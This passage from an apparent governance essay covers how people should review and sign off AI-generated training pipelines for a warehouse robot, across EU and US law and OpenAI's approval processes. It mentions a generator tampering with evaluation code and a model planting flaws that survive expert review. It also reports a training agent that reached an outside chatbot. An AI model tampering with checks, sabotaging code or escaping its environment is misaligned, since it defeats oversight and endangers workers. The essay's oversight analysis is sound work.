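The first three parts take seven hours. The learning rule comes fourth, even though it is as likely to be faulty as the reward, because a bad learning rule usually produces a bad agent, which a sound evaluator will detect. The 10% value of $m$ for the learning rule therefore depends on somebody having checked the evaluator. If the evaluator is broken and $m$ rises to 90%, an hour spent on the learning rule is worth $4,500. This is the main reason to read the evaluator first.

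Permissions determine which files, networks and machines the generator and the trained agent can reach. The reader should find out whether the generator could write to the folder with the evaluation code, whether it had internet access, and whether the program holds passwords for anything besides this robot. If training takes place on a real robot, or the reviewer plans to run the code, the reader should check permissions first, because a fault in them can do harm before anyone looks at a score.

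When the learning rule is a network, as in DiscoRL, the eight hours are better spent on experiments. Fixed checks and an AI reviewer can do most of the reviewing for the remaining code, but a person should still read a random sample because AI reviewers make mistakes.

The order also depends on what the company wants to know. A team that hopes to reuse the learning rule on other robots should move the rule up the order, because its success in this warehouse may rely on something specific to that site.

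### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Using a trained policy to assign tasks to warehouse workers according to their individual behaviour would be a listed use. Whether the delivery robot counts as high-risk depends on product-safety law.

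The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A company can't pass this role to the language model that wrote the pipeline.

The European Commission's *Annex 4* sets out what the provider's mandatory technical documentation must contain. The documentation must explain in general terms how the system and its algorithms work, which design decisions mattered most, and the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also state what the system optimises for, how much the parameters matter, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply. The provider must also describe how it used third-party tools, which would presumably include a generator bought from an AI company.

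Article 12 of the Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically while it operates, so that people can trace dangerous situations afterwards. For the robot, that would be a log of its trips. The article doesn't mention the generator's run log, which records how the design came about.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it. An operator with a stop button, good training and a list of known failures could do much of this without seeing the reward function.

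None of these duties binds providers of high-risk systems yet. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, which also reports that the start date for the EU AI Office's full enforcement role remained 2 August 2026.

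A provider could probably comply with the Act's wording even if no person had read the algorithm. The Act requires an accurate description but doesn't specify that a person must have studied the code. A generator can write a description, and systems like Agent² already attach reasons to their choices. But the provider answers for the description's accuracy, and A-LAMP's formal model of the inventory task omitted the size of a penalty that its program must have used. A provider that forwards such a text unread takes the risk that it doesn't match the code. Regulators haven't yet had to decide how much checking they expect.

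### Three American state laws

The state laws cover a narrower group of companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company that only uses such a model to design a warehouse robot isn't a frontier developer. If the model's developer used a generated algorithm to train its next frontier model, these laws would apply to that new model.

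They are also about much larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law, defines a severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A robot that injures one worker falls far below that threshold.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report incidents and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first to require annual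 independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | When it applies | What the developer has to provide | Could it comply with an unread algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Accurate description of the design, logs and human oversight during use | Probably, at its own risk |
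| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Yes, unless its framework promises a reading |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published framework, faster incident reports | Yes, with the same exception |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar duties and an annual independent audit | Yes, but the auditor may ask about it |

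The exception in the third column of answers could matter because SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If that framework required a person to read the evaluation code and the reward function before a large training run, skipping the reading would be a breach. But a developer doesn't have to make that promise, and one that worries about liability has a reason to keep its commitments vague.

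### Approval inside the company

Developers also set their own conditions for moving a model from one stage to the next. Two of OpenAI's recent documents deal directly with training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for them.

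In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model moves to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of real work by the company's coding agent. OpenAI treats the move to internal use as a large change in risk because the models staff use can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

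These reviews examine the trained model and the protections around it. As described, they don't include checking whether anyone has read the procedure that trained the model. OpenAI justifies strict controls during research partly on the grounds that training involves a huge number of actions that no person looks at individually.

Passing such a review doesn't prove safety either. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused access to a model after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests hadn't captured.

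Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns legal responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. It also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

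Reading the code would also no longer be enough if the generator reached the second of OpenAI's three risk tiers for loss of control, where a model "can insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". A careful person could read all five parts of the robot's pipeline and still approve a planted fault. In that case, at least the evaluator should come from people or from a system that the generator can't influence.

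### Named and informed approvers

Companies often assume that the *named* approver, who signs the release, is also an *informed* approver, who could explain what the design rewards, what evidence supports it and how it might fail.

The roles of reader, approver and answerable person are easy to assign badly when code is generated. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, keeps hearing from engineers who have to take responsibility for code whose supposed authors accepted whatever the AI produced. The reviewer approves the change, but nobody has thought it through. On the Claude Code team, the only human involved in a change can be its author. That works if the author understands the change. Otherwise, the change has a named approver but nobody who understands it.

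A named approver who isn't informed can take the blame for a failure but was in no position to prevent it. Before signing for the robot, the approver should be able to answer these questions without asking the generator:

- Which number picked the winning design, and could the generator have changed how the program calculates it?
- What could the robot do, other than its job, that would earn as much reward?
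- Which hazards can't it detect?
- Which parts has no person read, and what evidence takes the place of reading?
- What result would make you withdraw the approval?

No one person needs to know all of this first-hand. An engineer who read the evaluator can sign for it, and a safety officer who watched the staged encounters can sign for those. The final approver then relies on people who can answer follow-up questions, and the records from the search let an outsider check their answers.

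If the company decides that nobody will read the learning rule, whoever made that decision should still sign for it and state the reason, such as 16 successful retraining runs. If the rule later fails in a new warehouse, that person can explain what the company knew and why it seemed sufficient. They are answerable for the decision to use the rule unread, even if the AI introduced the fault.

### Cost, trade secrets and box-ticking

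Oversight costs money. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For a small robotics company, even a day of an expert's time per pipeline can be a significant expense. But unlike the cost of monitoring, the cost of reading an evaluator doesn't grow with the size of the training run, and skipping that reading can be expensive too. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service, 日本時事新聞 reports. A company whose pipelines never leave a simulator can reasonably read less.

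Developers also object that outsiders who read their training code could leak it. To prevent this, developers can have outsiders read the code in an environment the developer controls. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), whose assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It protects secrets, though the assessors still depend on the company for access. A supplier of robot pipelines could do something similar on a smaller scale by letting customers read the evaluator and the reward function on the supplier's computers.

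The hardest objection to answer is that approval turns into box-ticking, because the record of existing safety policies partly supports it. Many of these policies promise internal and external oversight, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack mechanisms for independent oversight of safety decisions. A language model could fill in a form with the five questions above, and a manager could sign it without checking the answers.

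A company can test whether an approver signs everything by occasionally sending them a pipeline with a planted fault in the evaluator or the reward function, and stopping the release if they sign. Five such tests are enough, because an approver who catches 80% of these faults would miss all five with a probability of $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. Approvers will learn to look for the kinds of fault that the company plants, so the company should keep changing them.
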